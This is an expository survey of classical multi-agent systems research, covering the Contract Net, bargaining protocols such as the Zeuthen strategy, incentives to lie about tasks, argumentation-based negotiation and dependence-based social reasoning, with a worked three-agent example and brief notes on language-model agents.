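# Trust, conflict, dependence, norms and power among artificial agents: the classical models and how far they apply to language-model agents

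## Agents, goals and the assumption that agents help each other

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's goals. An agent here is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. Examples of such systems are sensors and computers that jointly track the ships in a stretch of sea, and scheduling programs that fix a meeting on behalf of different people. Research on these systems was under way by 1980. *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (Wooldridge, 2026) describes the field's original metaphor as a team of experts with different skills who cooperate on a problem too hard for any one of them. Such experts share a purpose, but from the mid-1980s researchers also studied agents that do not, and they needed models of how agents can relate to one another.

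Those models deal with five relations. Two agents are in conflict when their goals, plans or claims on a resource cannot all be satisfied. One agent depends on another for a goal when it cannot reach the goal alone and the other can perform the missing action or supply the missing resource. Social power is the converse of dependence, the second agent's ability to help or hinder the first agent's goals. A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids behaviour in a group, though an agent may be able to break it. Trust is one agent's estimate of, or beliefs about, another agent's ability and willingness to do what the first relies on it to do.

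### Agents and the belief-desire-intention model

Researchers never agreed on a stricter definition of "agent". Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, distinguished a weak notion from a strong one. Under the weak notion, an agent runs without direct intervention by people or other programs and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It exchanges messages with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative to pursue its goals. Under the strong notion, researchers also describe or build the agent using concepts normally applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

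The computer scientist Yoav Shoham, cited by Wooldridge and Jennings, pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is not useful, because the wiring explains the switch more simply. Mental terms such as "believes" become useful when a program is so complex that explaining its behaviour mechanically is impractical.

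In the belief-desire-intention model, each mental term has a definite function in the program. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explained the model through air-traffic management and described one such system, OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport. A system like this receives wind readings only from some aircraft, at some times and places, so it has to store a picture of the world and update it. Its beliefs are that stored picture, which may be wrong, and which a programmer can implement as a database or a set of logical formulas. Its desires are the objectives it has to serve, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01, and getting the most use out of the runway, which may not all be achievable together. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. Much of the literature uses "goals" for what Rao and Georgeff call "desires", although they reserved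 "desires" for objectives that may clash.

The third component, the agent's chosen plan, is the least obvious, since a program could use its beliefs and desires to work out the best action again at every step. Rao and Georgeff objected that recalculating takes time the system needs for acting, and that the wind may change during the calculation. An ordinary computer program has the opposite fault of running to the end even when events have made its plan pointless. An agent that stores its plan can keep to it and reconsider only after a significant change.

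Designers choose how readily an agent gives up a plan. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with the plan. A "single-minded" agent accepts new beliefs and drops the plan if they require it, and an "open-minded" one will also drop it because its desires have changed. The difference matters to another agent that builds on the plan, because an open-minded partner may abandon a job that is still feasible.

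### Cooperative problem solving and the Contract Net

Around 1980 the subject was called cooperative distributed problem solving. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, defined it as the cooperative solution of problems by a decentralised and loosely coupled collection of problem solvers. The solvers have to cooperate because none of them has enough information to solve the whole problem. In a decentralised system both control and data are distributed, and in a loosely coupled one each solver spends most of its time computing rather than communicating. Loose coupling was practical because machines could compute faster than they could send results over a distance. Control was decentralised because a single controlling machine would become a bottleneck, and its failure would stop the whole system.

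When no controller assigns tasks, a machine with a task has to find a suitable idle machine itself. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, called this the connection problem and solved it with a procedure modelled on how firms put work out to tender. For each task, one machine, or node, acts as the manager, which monitors the task's execution and processes the results, and another acts as the contractor, which carries the task out. Any node can play either role, and often plays both at once for different tasks.

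Smith illustrated the protocol with a simulated network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have processing power but no sensors, so they must get signal data from other nodes. The exchange between nodes 25 and 42 runs as follows.

1. **Announcement.** Node 25 broadcasts the task in a message with four main slots. The first describes the task briefly and gives the node's position. The second sets the conditions for bidding: a bidder must have a sensor and must lie in the same area. The third lists what a bid should contain, here the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The fourth sets a deadline.
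2. **Bids.** Every eligible node ranks the announcements it has received, and a node may bid once it is idle. Sensor nodes rank the nearest manager highest, since distance makes communication harder, and they hold back until just before that manager's deadline in case a nearer one turns up. Node 42 bids with three sensors, two of one type and one of another.
3. **Award.** Node 25 looks for a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract that names two of the three. Bids are binding, so node 42 cannot now decline; if it wins several contracts, it works through them in order of receipt.
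4. **Report.** Node 42 sends back results, either in interim reports or in a final one. Node 25 can end the contract early with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts.

A contractor may split its task and announce the parts, becoming the manager of new contracts. A hierarchy can therefore form without anyone designing it in advance. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. Smith stressed that managers and contractors choose each other by their own criteria. For example, a sensor node picks a nearby manager, while the manager picks sensors that are usefully spread out.

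A node's choice about whether to bid is limited. Smith considered why an announcement might draw no bids, and provided replies with which nodes could explain that they were busy, ineligible, or occupied with tasks they ranked higher. A manager that receives the last reply can wait and announce the task again, since the node may soon finish the tasks it prefers. No reply covers a node that could do the work but sees no benefit in it, and the protocol has no step for payment. Davis and Smith acknowledged this, contrasting their systems with networks in which each machine already had its own job and cooperation meant compromise. In their case, a designer built the whole system from scratch for a single task, and they asked how "willing entities" could work as an effective team.

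The protocol also assumes what Wooldridge and Jennings call veracity, that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information. A manager in the Contract Net chooses among bidders based on what they report about themselves, and the protocol has no step for checking a bid before the award. A node that overstated its sensors would win more contracts. A designer who writes the software for every node has no reason to build such a node, so Smith did not need to guard against one.

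### Why separate owners broke the assumption

Davis and Smith took for granted that agents would be willing to help each other. Rosenschein and Genesereth named this the benevolent agent assumption in *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985). They observed that virtually all researchers in the field had given their agents identical or non-conflicting goals, and that such agents would share data and carry out whatever tasks others requested. In its simplest form, the assumption is that an agent helps whenever another asks and it is able to.

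Agents are usually expected to help each other because they share goals, but either can occur without the other. An agent may do a stranger's work for a fee without caring about the result, and an agent that shares a colleague's goal may still turn down a request because it has more urgent work toward that goal. Even the Contract Net allows for such refusals, since nodes rank tasks before they bid.

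Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that many useful agents would have different masters. An automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another secretary has to represent its own employer's wishes. Unmanned vehicles from two allied armies may meet in the field with different missions, and even enemy vehicles may both gain by avoiding a fight. They also saw a use for bargaining among agents with the same ultimate goal, since robots building a space station together can still clash when one runs low on fuel.

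The change is greatest in an open system, a multi-agent system that agents with different owners may enter or leave at any time. Smith's network was open in one respect, since a new node could start bidding without announcing itself. But the new node used the network's common language and worked on its one overall task. When agents have different owners, no single designer can determine a newcomer's goals or ensure that its messages are true.

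In an example from Davis and Smith, two managers, M and N, each want to hire one of two contractors, X and Y, and score their bids from 0 to 1.

| | Contractor X | Contractor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Manager M | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Manager N | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both managers prefer X. If M gets X and N is left with Y, their scores add up to 1.1. If M settles for Y, they add up to 1.6. Davis and Smith attributed the worse outcome to limited information, because neither manager knows the other's scores and exchanging them all would clog the network. In their few experiments, poor matches of this kind did not seriously harm performance. This explanation is right for agents with one common task, since M would give way once it knew the figures. But if M and N belong to different owners, M also needs a reason to give up 0.1 so that N can gain 0.6, such as a share of the gain. Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore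 gave each agent its own payoffs and let agents make binding promises, which opened the study of bargaining between self-interested agents.

### Language-model agents and orchestrators

A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions, and usually has tools and some stored memory. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast it with classical agents, whose beliefs, goals and plans programmers write out explicitly. A language-model agent's behaviour comes instead from patterns in the model's weights, steered by a prompt that sets its role, and it exchanges messages in ordinary language. A new fact in the prompt affects the current session but does not change the weights. Many groups of such agents have an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to the others and collects the results. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*,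 describes a coding tool in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report on a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database. An orchestrator resembles Smith's manager, except that it can assign work without waiting for bids. Researchers now dispute how far the older models of dependence and authority describe such groups.

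### A case with three agents

A small example shows these relations together. Agent A must deliver a report. It can write but cannot run the data analysis that the report needs. Agents B and C can both run the analysis. B needs a paper edited, which A can do, but C needs nothing from A. There is one computing slot a day, which A wants so that someone can run its analysis and C wants for its own work.

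Suppose first that one designer built all three agents for one shared task. The Contract Net handles most of the case. A announces the analysis, B and C bid when they are idle, A picks the better bid, and the contractor reports its results. The designer can decide in advance which job gets the slot by ranking the jobs by their value for the shared task.

If the three agents have different owners, C has no reason to bid, because it would lose a day's computing by giving up its slot. B has a reason to help, since A could do its editing in return, but the announcement's fields describe the task, the bidder and the deadline and were not designed for such an offer. B could announce the editing as a separate task, and A could bid for it. But neither contract would be conditional on the other, and if B finished the analysis first, A would have what it needed before it started editing.

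## Conflict and bargaining between self-interested agents, 1985 to 2000

Once researchers dropped the benevolence assumption, they had to work out how two agents with different owners could reach an agreement, and which one they should reach. They took most of their tools from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Deals as overlapping offers

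Rosenschein and Genesereth started from a payoff matrix, a table of what each agent receives for each combination of moves. In their model, each agent chooses one move and also submits an offer group, the set of joint moves it would accept. If the groups overlap, the joint moves they share form the deal, and a fair arbiter picks one of them. Both agents must then carry out their parts. If the groups do not overlap, each agent makes the move it had chosen in case there was no deal.

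They then proved which joint moves a rational agent can safely offer and which it can leave out. It can always offer the joint move that gives it the highest payoff, because an unmatched offer does no harm. If it assumes the other agents' offers are fixed in advance, it can leave out any other joint move that gives it no more than it could get without a deal. When the other agents are rational too, it can also leave out any joint move that is worse for everybody than some alternative.

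These results resolve the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two agents can cooperate or defect. An agent does best if it alone defects and worst if it alone cooperates. Both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, but without communication each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect. With offer groups, each agent offers the outcome in which it alone defects, knowing that the other will not match it. Each can leave out joint defection because both prefer joint cooperation. An agent therefore loses nothing by also offering joint cooperation, and the two groups overlap on that outcome. The deal must be binding, because an agent free to defect afterwards would still gain by doing so.

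The model allowed only one round of simultaneous offers. In some games, an agent that expects the other to accept almost anything does best by offering only its own favourite outcome. If both agents reason this way, their offers never overlap. Agents needed a way to start far apart and concede in steps.

### Rules of Encounter

Rosenschein developed such a procedure with Gilad Zlotkin at Hebrew University. Their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) treats bargaining as a design problem. It grew out of nine years of articles, according to Rosenschein's *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) imagine representatives of several companies meeting to decide how their programs will deal with one another. No company can dictate what another builds, but together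 they can choose a protocol, the rules for which deals an agent may propose and in what order. Each company then writes its own strategy for choosing among the permitted offers. In chess, the protocol would be the rules for moving the pieces, and the strategy would be a player's way of choosing a move.

The representatives want a protocol that leads to efficient deals. The main test of efficiency here is Pareto optimality, which a deal meets if no other deal would give one agent more without giving another less. The representatives also want stability, which means that no company gains by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Game theorists call a set of strategies with this property an equilibrium. Without stability, a company could profit by secretly reprogramming its agent.

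A protocol that works well in one setting may fail in another. *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making*, a survey of the field, credits Rosenschein and Zlotkin with identifying three kinds of domain and finding a different strategy for each.

| Domain | What an agent wants | Example | What the agents bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-oriented | To finish a list of jobs that cannot interfere with the other agent's jobs | Two postmen with letters for the same town | Who does which jobs |
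| State-oriented | Any final state that satisfies its goal | Two robots stacking the same blocks | A joint plan, and sometimes whose goal it achieves |
| Worth-oriented | A final state with as high a score as possible | Two robots pushing tiles into holes of different value | A joint plan, and how much of its goal each gives up |

The postmen's goals never clash, since each could deliver its own letters alone. They still bargain because each wants to walk less.

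### Conflicts over goals, resources and beliefs

Real conflict first appears in the state-oriented domain. If one robot wants the orange block on the blue one and the other wants the reverse, no plan satisfies both. The conflict is over goals, so more blocks or more time would not remove it. The robots can still agree to work together up to a useful intermediate state and then toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete. In a worth-oriented domain they can compromise more, because each can accept a somewhat lower score.

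In the earlier example, agents A and C conflict over a resource, the computing slot. Their goals are compatible, and a second slot would end the dispute. A designer could also prevent it with a rule that agents alternate days.

Agents can also disagree because they hold different beliefs. Suppose A and C both want the more urgent job to run first, but A thinks C's deadline is on Friday and C thinks it is today. They will propose incompatible plans. A copy of the schedule would show which agent is wrong and settle the matter. Trading concessions would be a poor remedy, since one agent might give something up unnecessarily.

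### The conflict deal and the negotiation set

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, worked out their protocol for the two postmen. Each postman has a set of letters and must return to the post office after delivering them. Only walking costs anything. A deal divides all the letters between the two, and its utility to a postman is the walking it saves:

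Utility to agent *i* = Cost(*i*'s original letters) − Cost(*i*'s letters under the deal)

A postman who would walk 8 units alone and walks 5 under a deal has a utility of 3.

If the talks fail, each postman delivers its own letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this outcome the conflict deal, and its utility is 0 for both agents. A rational agent rejects any deal that gives it less than that. The agents bargain only over the negotiation set, which contains the deals that give neither agent less than 0 and are Pareto optimal.

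### The monotonic concession protocol

The bargaining proceeds in rounds.

1. Both agents propose a deal from the negotiation set at the same time.
2. If one agent finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own, they adopt that proposal. If this is true of both agents, they adopt the proposal for which the product of their two utilities is larger, and toss a coin if the products are equal.
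3. Otherwise they go to another round. Each agent may repeat its last proposal or concede, but it may never demand more than it did before.
4. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks end with the conflict deal.

Because the postmen have finitely many ways to divide the letters and neither can take back a concession, the talks always end. But the protocol leaves open which agent should concede. Zlotkin and Rosenschein adopted a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who compared how willing each side is to risk a breakdown. For agent A facing agent C, the measure is:

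Risk(A) = (utility to A of A's offer − utility to A of C's offer) / utility to A of A's offer

The numerator is what A loses by accepting C's offer, and the denominator is what A loses if the talks fail. To derive the formula, suppose A thinks C will stand firm with probability *p*. If A stands firm too, it gets nothing with probability *p* and its own offer otherwise, so standing firm is worth (1 − *p*) times the value of that offer to A. This beats accepting C's offer only while *p* is below Risk(A), so the risk value is the highest chance of failure that A can rationally tolerate. If A's own offer is worth 0 to it, A has nothing to lose and its risk is 1.

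Under the Zeuthen strategy, an agent opens with the deal in the negotiation set that gives the other agent the least. After each round, the agent with the lower risk value concedes, or both concede if their values are equal. A conceding agent gives up just enough to make the other agent the next to concede.

### One round over the computing slot

Suppose the slot stays idle unless A and C agree on who uses it. A proposes to take today's slot and leave C tomorrow's. C proposes the reverse. The offers have these values:

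| | Worth to A | Worth to C |
|---|---|---|
| A's offer | 8 | 2 |
| C's offer | 4 | 6 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

A's risk is (8 − 4) / 8 = 0.50, and C's is (6 − 2) / 6 = 0.67. A has more to lose than C from a breakdown, relative to what each would give up by accepting the other's offer, so A concedes.

A can make a concession without accepting C's offer outright. Suppose it offers C the next two slots instead of one, a deal worth 7 to A and 4 to C. A's risk is now (7 − 4) / 7 = 0.43 and C's is (6 − 4) / 6 = 0.33, so C has to concede next. If the negotiation set contains no deal between this one and C's original offer, C accepts. A smaller concession, worth 7.5 to A and 3 to C, would not have made C concede next, because A's risk of 0.47 would still have been lower than C's 0.50.

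The product of the two agents' utilities is 8 × 2 = 16 for A's first offer, 4 × 6 = 24 for C's offer, and 7 × 4 = 28 for A's second offer. Algebra shows that the agent with the lower risk always has the offer with the smaller product, so each concession has to raise the product. John Harsanyi proved that two agents who follow Zeuthen's rule end at the deal with the highest product. John Nash had derived the same solution from general assumptions about rationality and symmetry.

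Using a product also means that owners don't have to score outcomes on the same scale. If C's owner used a scale ten times larger, all the products would grow tenfold and their order would stay the same, whereas the order of the sums could change. Agents with different owners have no common scale, so not needing one was a considerable advantage.

### Why the Zeuthen strategy needed repair

When two agents' risk values are equal, one can gain by refusing to concede. In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, two postmen each have one letter for the same address, so one of them should carry both. Each first proposes that the other do it. Their risks are equal, so both concede by offering to carry both letters, and they toss a coin to decide who goes. But if one postman knows that the other follows the Zeuthen strategy, he can repeat his first proposal, and the other will concede alone and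 always have to make the trip. The strategy is therefore not in equilibrium.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein offered two fixes. The agents can choose at random, with calculated probabilities, whether to concede in a last round of this kind. This is an equilibrium, but there is some chance that neither concedes and the talks fail. Alternatively, the agents can propose mixed deals, in which a weighted coin decides who does which share of the work. The ordinary Zeuthen strategy is then in equilibrium, because the agents can divide the expected work as finely as they like.

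### When lying about tasks pays

The calculations so far require each agent to know the other's letters. Agents that lack this information can begin by announcing their letters, but this gives each a reason to lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered an agent that hides a letter and one that invents a letter. They assumed that an agent caught lying during the talks faces an unlimited penalty, and that nobody discovers a lie after the talks end.

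In the first example, the town's roads form a loop 8 units long. Postman A has letters for two houses and postman B has a letter for a third. Each would walk 8 units alone, but one trip around the loop delivers everything. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, and each saves 4 units on average. If A hides the letter for a house near the post office, A appears to need a walk of only 6 units, so B cannot expect A to agree to walk 8. B has to make the trip and carry A's declared letter, while A secretly walks 2 units to deliver the hidden one and so saves 6 units instead of an average of 4.

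Mixed deals remove this gain. The agents now weight the coin so that their apparent savings are equal. If *p* is A's chance of making the long trip, A appears to save 6 − 8*p* and B saves 8*p*, so *p* = 3/8. But even when A avoids the long trip, it must walk 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected walk is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, so it saves 3.75 units, slightly less than if it had told the truth.

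A postman can also lie by inventing a letter. Suppose both postmen have letters for a near place and a far place, and A claims to have another letter for somewhere beyond the near place. If B took that side of town, it would have to walk further than if it worked alone, so A gets that side. A then walks only to the near place and saves 4 units of walking, instead of the 3 it could expect if it told the truth. Under a mixed deal, where a coin toss decides who makes which deliveries, B may be assigned the invented letter and will then ask A to hand it over. If the penalty for lying is severe enough, this risk of exposure makes the lie irrational.

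However, a postman could use a decoy, claiming to have a letter that doesn't exist and writing it on the spot when asked for it. In 1996, Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that no lie about tasks benefits an agent if the domain is concave and the agents use all-or-nothing deals, in which a weighted coin decides who does all the work. A domain is concave if an extra set of jobs never adds more work to a longer list than to a shorter list contained in it. Agents that share database queries satisfy this condition, but postmen in an arbitrary town do not, so a decoy can still benefit a postman. Whether honesty is the best strategy therefore depends on the structure of the work as well as the bargaining rules.

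### Changing the other agent's mind

An agent in these protocols can change its offers but not what the other agent wants. Katia Sycara's PERSUADER, a late-1980s program that mediated simulated disputes between a company and a union, could change both its proposals and what the parties wanted. It built proposals from past cases and estimated how each party would value them across issues such as wages and job security. If a party rejected a proposal, the program could revise it or argue for it. For example, it could warn the union that a larger pay rise would lead the company to cut jobs. If the union then gave more weight to job security, it would value the same proposal more highly. Zlotkin and Rosenschein noted that goals in their own work, unlike in Sycara's, stay fixed throughout the talks.

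Simon Parsons, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings formalized this approach in logic in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (1998). Their agents give reasons for their proposals, and another agent can attack either the conclusion or one of the reasons. In their best-known example, one agent needs a nail to hang a picture, and a second agent has a nail but wants it to hang a mirror. The first agent explains that a screw and a screwdriver would also hang the mirror, and offers both in exchange for the nail. Without the explanation, the second agent would have seen no use for them and refused. Now that it believes it can hang the mirror with the screw, the two agents no longer compete for the nail.

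Arguments can also reverse the result of a Zeuthen calculation. Suppose A tells C that the data for C's job will not arrive until tomorrow. C now values A's original offer at 5 instead of 2, while its own offer stays at 6. C's risk falls to (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17, below A's 0.50, and C has to concede. A false statement would have the same effect if C believed it. An agent open to argument therefore has to judge whether what it is told is true, which an agent that only compares offers can largely avoid.

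### The dispute over economic rationality

In *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), the Italian cognitive scientists Conte and Castelfranchi objected to the starting point of all this work. They argued that game theory takes agents' social needs and abilities for granted, because the structure of the game already contains them. In their view, the many game-theoretic studies of how cooperation emerges explain the large-scale effects of interactions but take the interactions themselves as given. In the slot example, the values 8, 2, 4 and 6 determine who concedes, but they do not explain why A has to deal with C. Conte and Castelfranchi wanted to derive that need from the agents' dependence on each other.

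Castelfranchi made a second objection at a 1997 panel discussion, published as *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998). He accepted decision theory as a formal method for choosing among whatever goals an agent has, including altruistic ones. But he thought economists and game theorists tended to add assumptions of selfishness and profit-seeking to it. He also denied that goals are interchangeable. An agent that maximises utility looks for the use of its resources that brings the highest return, whereas a goal-directed agent starts with a particular result to achieve and looks for the means.

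David, Sichman and Coelho (1999), in *On being responsible*, gave the example of companies that spend heavily on a newspaper solely for prestige. This is a weak case against utility, since one can assign a value to prestige. *Endogenous games with goals* (2013) makes the idea stricter by defining a goal as a state that an agent would not trade for a non-goal state at any payoff. In one of its games, the players could receive 3 each, but the goal of both is the outcome that pays them 1 each. A bargaining procedure based only on payoffs would move them away from their goal. One could add a large bonus to the payoffs of goal states, but a large enough side payment would still exceed it.

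The game theorist Ken Binmore replied on the panel that a workable society cannot rely on its members being saints. He argued that only equilibria last, because people respond to incentives, and that defining an equilibrium requires a theory of individual action. He answered the complaint that real agents cannot calculate without limit by saying that economists already model agents as simple machines and penalize them for complexity. Zlotkin and Rosenschein had argued that game theory suits programs better than people in some respects, because a program is a complete strategy, which a person rarely settles on in advance, and its designer can write down its utilities explicitly.

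Binmore's reply is strong where agents have different owners. Castelfranchi had suggested that designers could make agents serve a group by rewarding them or by building in concern for others, but an owner who builds in such concern may lose out to one who does not. However, the reply does not explain why an agent needs a particular partner. The two approaches also differ more in how they explain behaviour than in the behaviour itself. Dastani's *What is a Joint Goal?* describes agents that decide by rules about beliefs and desires, and shows that a group of them acts as if it were maximising the joint goals it achieves.

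### Known utilities, stable preferences and binding deals

The bargaining protocols require each agent to know what every deal is worth to both sides. If A does not know C's values of 2 and 6, it can compute its own risk but not C's, so it cannot tell which of them should concede, or even identify the negotiation set. Agents can provide the missing information by announcing their tasks, but only where the rules make honesty in each agent's interest.

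Preferences also have to stay the same while the agents bargain. If C's values change between rounds, an offer that was a sufficient concession may no longer be one, and the proof does not guarantee that the talks end at the deal with the highest product. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that each negotiation stands alone, so an agent neither repays past favours nor protects its reputation for future dealings.

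Finally, the deal needs enforcement. In the slot example, A takes today's slot in return for leaving C the next two. By tomorrow A has its analysis and no longer needs C's agreement. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that each agent could verify whether the other had done its part, and that outside enforcement would stop agents from breaking a public agreement. If A can take the third slot anyway, C should not value the offer at 4 and no longer has the same reason to accept it.

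## Power and dependence between agents, 1990 to 2005

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen could each finish their rounds alone, and they bargained only to walk less. Agent A, however, cannot produce its report unless another agent runs the data analysis. In 1990 Castelfranchi argued that researchers on multi-agent systems had overlooked this kind of need and the social power it creates. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, proposed a computational theory of dependence. They held that when one agent depends on another, we can predict that the dependent agent will want to influence the other and that the other has the power to influence it.

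### Why agents interact and how they get help

The theory has to explain why an autonomous agent interacts with others at all, and how it gets another agent to adopt its goal as its own. *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) explains the first by dependence and the second by social power. A approaches B because A needs the analysis. B may agree because A can edit B's paper and could refuse to. A has no such power over C, which needs nothing from A. Power in this sense comes from what an agent can do or controls, not from a role the rules give it.

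An earlier paper by Sichman and Demazeau, *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*, contrasts this approach with game-theoretic work. In that work, agents are alike and self-sufficient, and they cooperate to raise their utility or to keep out of each other's way. Sichman and Demazeau start instead from differences in ability. Their example is a PhD student who has to enrol at a university. He can get the forms and fill them in, but only his advisor can sign one of the fields. The advisor shares the student's goal because he wants him in his research team, so he signs.

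A later restatement, *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), adds probabilities to the definition of dependence. It defines a task as a goal together with the action that achieves it. An agent is able to carry out a task if its probability of success is above a high threshold, and unable if it is below a low one. Between the two, its ability is uncertain. The restatement also counts A as dependent on B when A has the means but would find B's more convenient. Under this wider definition, the postmen depend on each other too, and the contrast with game theory becomes one of degree.

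### What changes when agents know of their dependence

Dependence of this kind is objective. A depends on B as soon as A needs the analysis and B can run it, even if A has never heard of B. This relation determines whether A's report can succeed and whether B's help would be useful. But A chooses whom to approach based on its beliefs, so the objective relation alone does not predict what A will do.

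If those beliefs are wrong, A may rely on an agent that cannot run the analysis, or look for help with something it could have done itself. If B does not know that A needs it, B cannot use its power over A to ask for editing in return. According to *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, an agent can therefore gain power over others merely by learning what it can already do. A third layer consists of what each agent believes about the other's beliefs. If A thinks B already knows that they need each other, A can make a proposal without first explaining why B should be interested.

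### The social reasoning mechanism

In 1994 Jaime Sichman, Rosaria Conte, Castelfranchi and Yves Demazeau turned the theory into a social reasoning mechanism, the part of an agent's program that works out which agents it needs and which need it. Each agent stores a private "external description", with an entry for every agent including itself. Each entry lists that agent's goals and plans, the actions it can perform and the resources it controls. The original theory did not include plans, but the mechanism needs them because whether A needs B depends on how A intends to reach its goal.

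An agent fills in these entries from messages, its own perception and inference, and records the source of each. Any of these sources can mislead. In an example from Sichman and Demazeau, an agent learns that another agent was born in Brazil and infers that it speaks Portuguese, which may be false if the other agent left Brazil at age one.

Suppose that C's own work is a forecast. Leaving resources aside for now, A's external description might look like this:

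| Agent | Goals | Actions | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Report | Write, edit | Report: run analysis, write. Paper: draft, edit |
| B | Paper | Run analysis, draft | Report: run analysis, write. Paper: draft, edit |
| C | Forecast | Run analysis | Forecast: run analysis |

An agent may have a plan for a goal it does not pursue. For example, agent A knows how to produce a paper but is not trying to produce one.

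From these entries the mechanism derives a goal situation, which relates one agent to one goal. There are four:

- **No goal.** The agent does not have this goal. This is A's situation with respect to the paper.
- **No plans.** The agent has the goal but knows no way to achieve it.
- **Autonomous.** At least one of the agent's plans for the goal contains only actions it can perform. C is autonomous for the forecast.
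- **Dependent.** The agent has plans for the goal, but each contains some action it cannot perform. A is dependent for the report and B for the paper.

"Autonomous" here means only self-sufficient. D'Inverno and Luck (1996) objected in *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks* that, by this definition, a pocket calculator would be autonomous for adding numbers. They reserved the word for agents that generate their own goals.

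When A is dependent for a goal, it looks for particular agents that could help. A depends on B for goal *g* if, for some plan *p* that achieves *g* and some action *a*:

*p* uses *a*, A cannot perform *a*, and B can perform *a*

D'Inverno and Luck found that the 1994 definition had left out the condition that A itself cannot perform the action. Under that definition, A would depend for its report on any agent able to write text, even though A can write. The 2001 statement includes the condition, but their other objection still applies to it. If A had another plan, in which a fourth agent supplied ready-made figures, A would still count as depending on B, although it could do without B. They suggested that A really depends on B only if all of A's plans need something from B, and that otherwise B is merely a possible helper.

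### Computing the dependence situations

Agent A next works out its dependence situation toward each of the other agents. A dependence situation relates two agents and a goal, and includes whether each agent needs the other. Two agents are mutually dependent if they need each other for the same goal, which leads to cooperation. They are reciprocally dependent if they need each other for different goals, which leads to exchange. The calculation has three steps.

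1. **A's own needs, by A's plans.** A's only plan for the report includes the analysis, which A cannot run. B and C can, so A depends on each of them.
2. **The others' needs, still by A's plans.** B wants a paper. A's plan for a paper includes editing, which A can do and B cannot, so B depends on A. None of A's plans shows C needing anything from A.
3. **The same check by the other agent's plans.** A repeats the first two steps for B, using the plans it believes B to have. B has plans for both the report and the paper, so the result is the same, and A concludes that B is also aware of their need for each other.

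Sichman and Demazeau chose these steps to keep the calculation small. An agent could instead reason about every pair of agents using everyone's plans, but the number of combinations would soon make this impractical.

There are six possible results. The examples show which agents would stand in each situation toward A.

| Situation | What A infers about the other agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A does not need it for this goal | An agent that can only draft papers |
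| Unilateral dependence | A needs it, but it does not need A | C |
| Locally believed reciprocal dependence | Each needs the other for a different goal, by A's plans only | B, if it had no plan for a report |
| Mutually believed reciprocal dependence | The same, by both agents' plans | B |
| Locally believed mutual dependence | Each needs the other for the same goal, by A's plans only | A co-author of the report who has no plan for it |
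| Mutually believed mutual dependence | The same, by both agents' plans | A co-author who has the same plan as A |

The result depends heavily on what A knows. If A had no plan for a paper, it would not discover in the second step that B needs editing. B would then look the same as C, and A would have no reason to ask one before the other.

### Why A asks B first

Sichman and Demazeau use the dependence situations to predict which agents are most likely to accept a proposal. They rank partners in this order:

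1. mutually believed mutual dependence
2. mutually believed reciprocal dependence and locally believed mutual dependence, with no order between them
3. locally believed reciprocal dependence
4. unilateral dependence

An agent in the independence situation cannot perform the missing action, so there is no point in asking it.

This order depends on whether the partner must be convinced of the two-way need and on what it gets in return. Mutually believed dependence ranks above locally believed dependence because a partner that already knows of the need does not have to be convinced of it, which saves messages. Under unilateral dependence the partner gets nothing in return. Under reciprocal dependence one agent has to act first, and it may be unsure whether the other will return the favour. Under mutual dependence both want the same result, so neither gains by abandoning the other halfway. The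 two considerations conflict when one possible partner shares A's goal but does not know of the two-way need, and another knows of the need but has a different goal. The ranking does not settle which one A should choose.

B is in the second group and C is in the fourth, so A asks B first. The Contract Net would not have given this result, since its manager compares what bidders can do, and C may be just as good at running the analysis. D'Inverno and Luck, in *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action*, suggest a further criterion, preferring plans that need the fewest cooperating agents, but it would not help A here because A needs one helper in either case.

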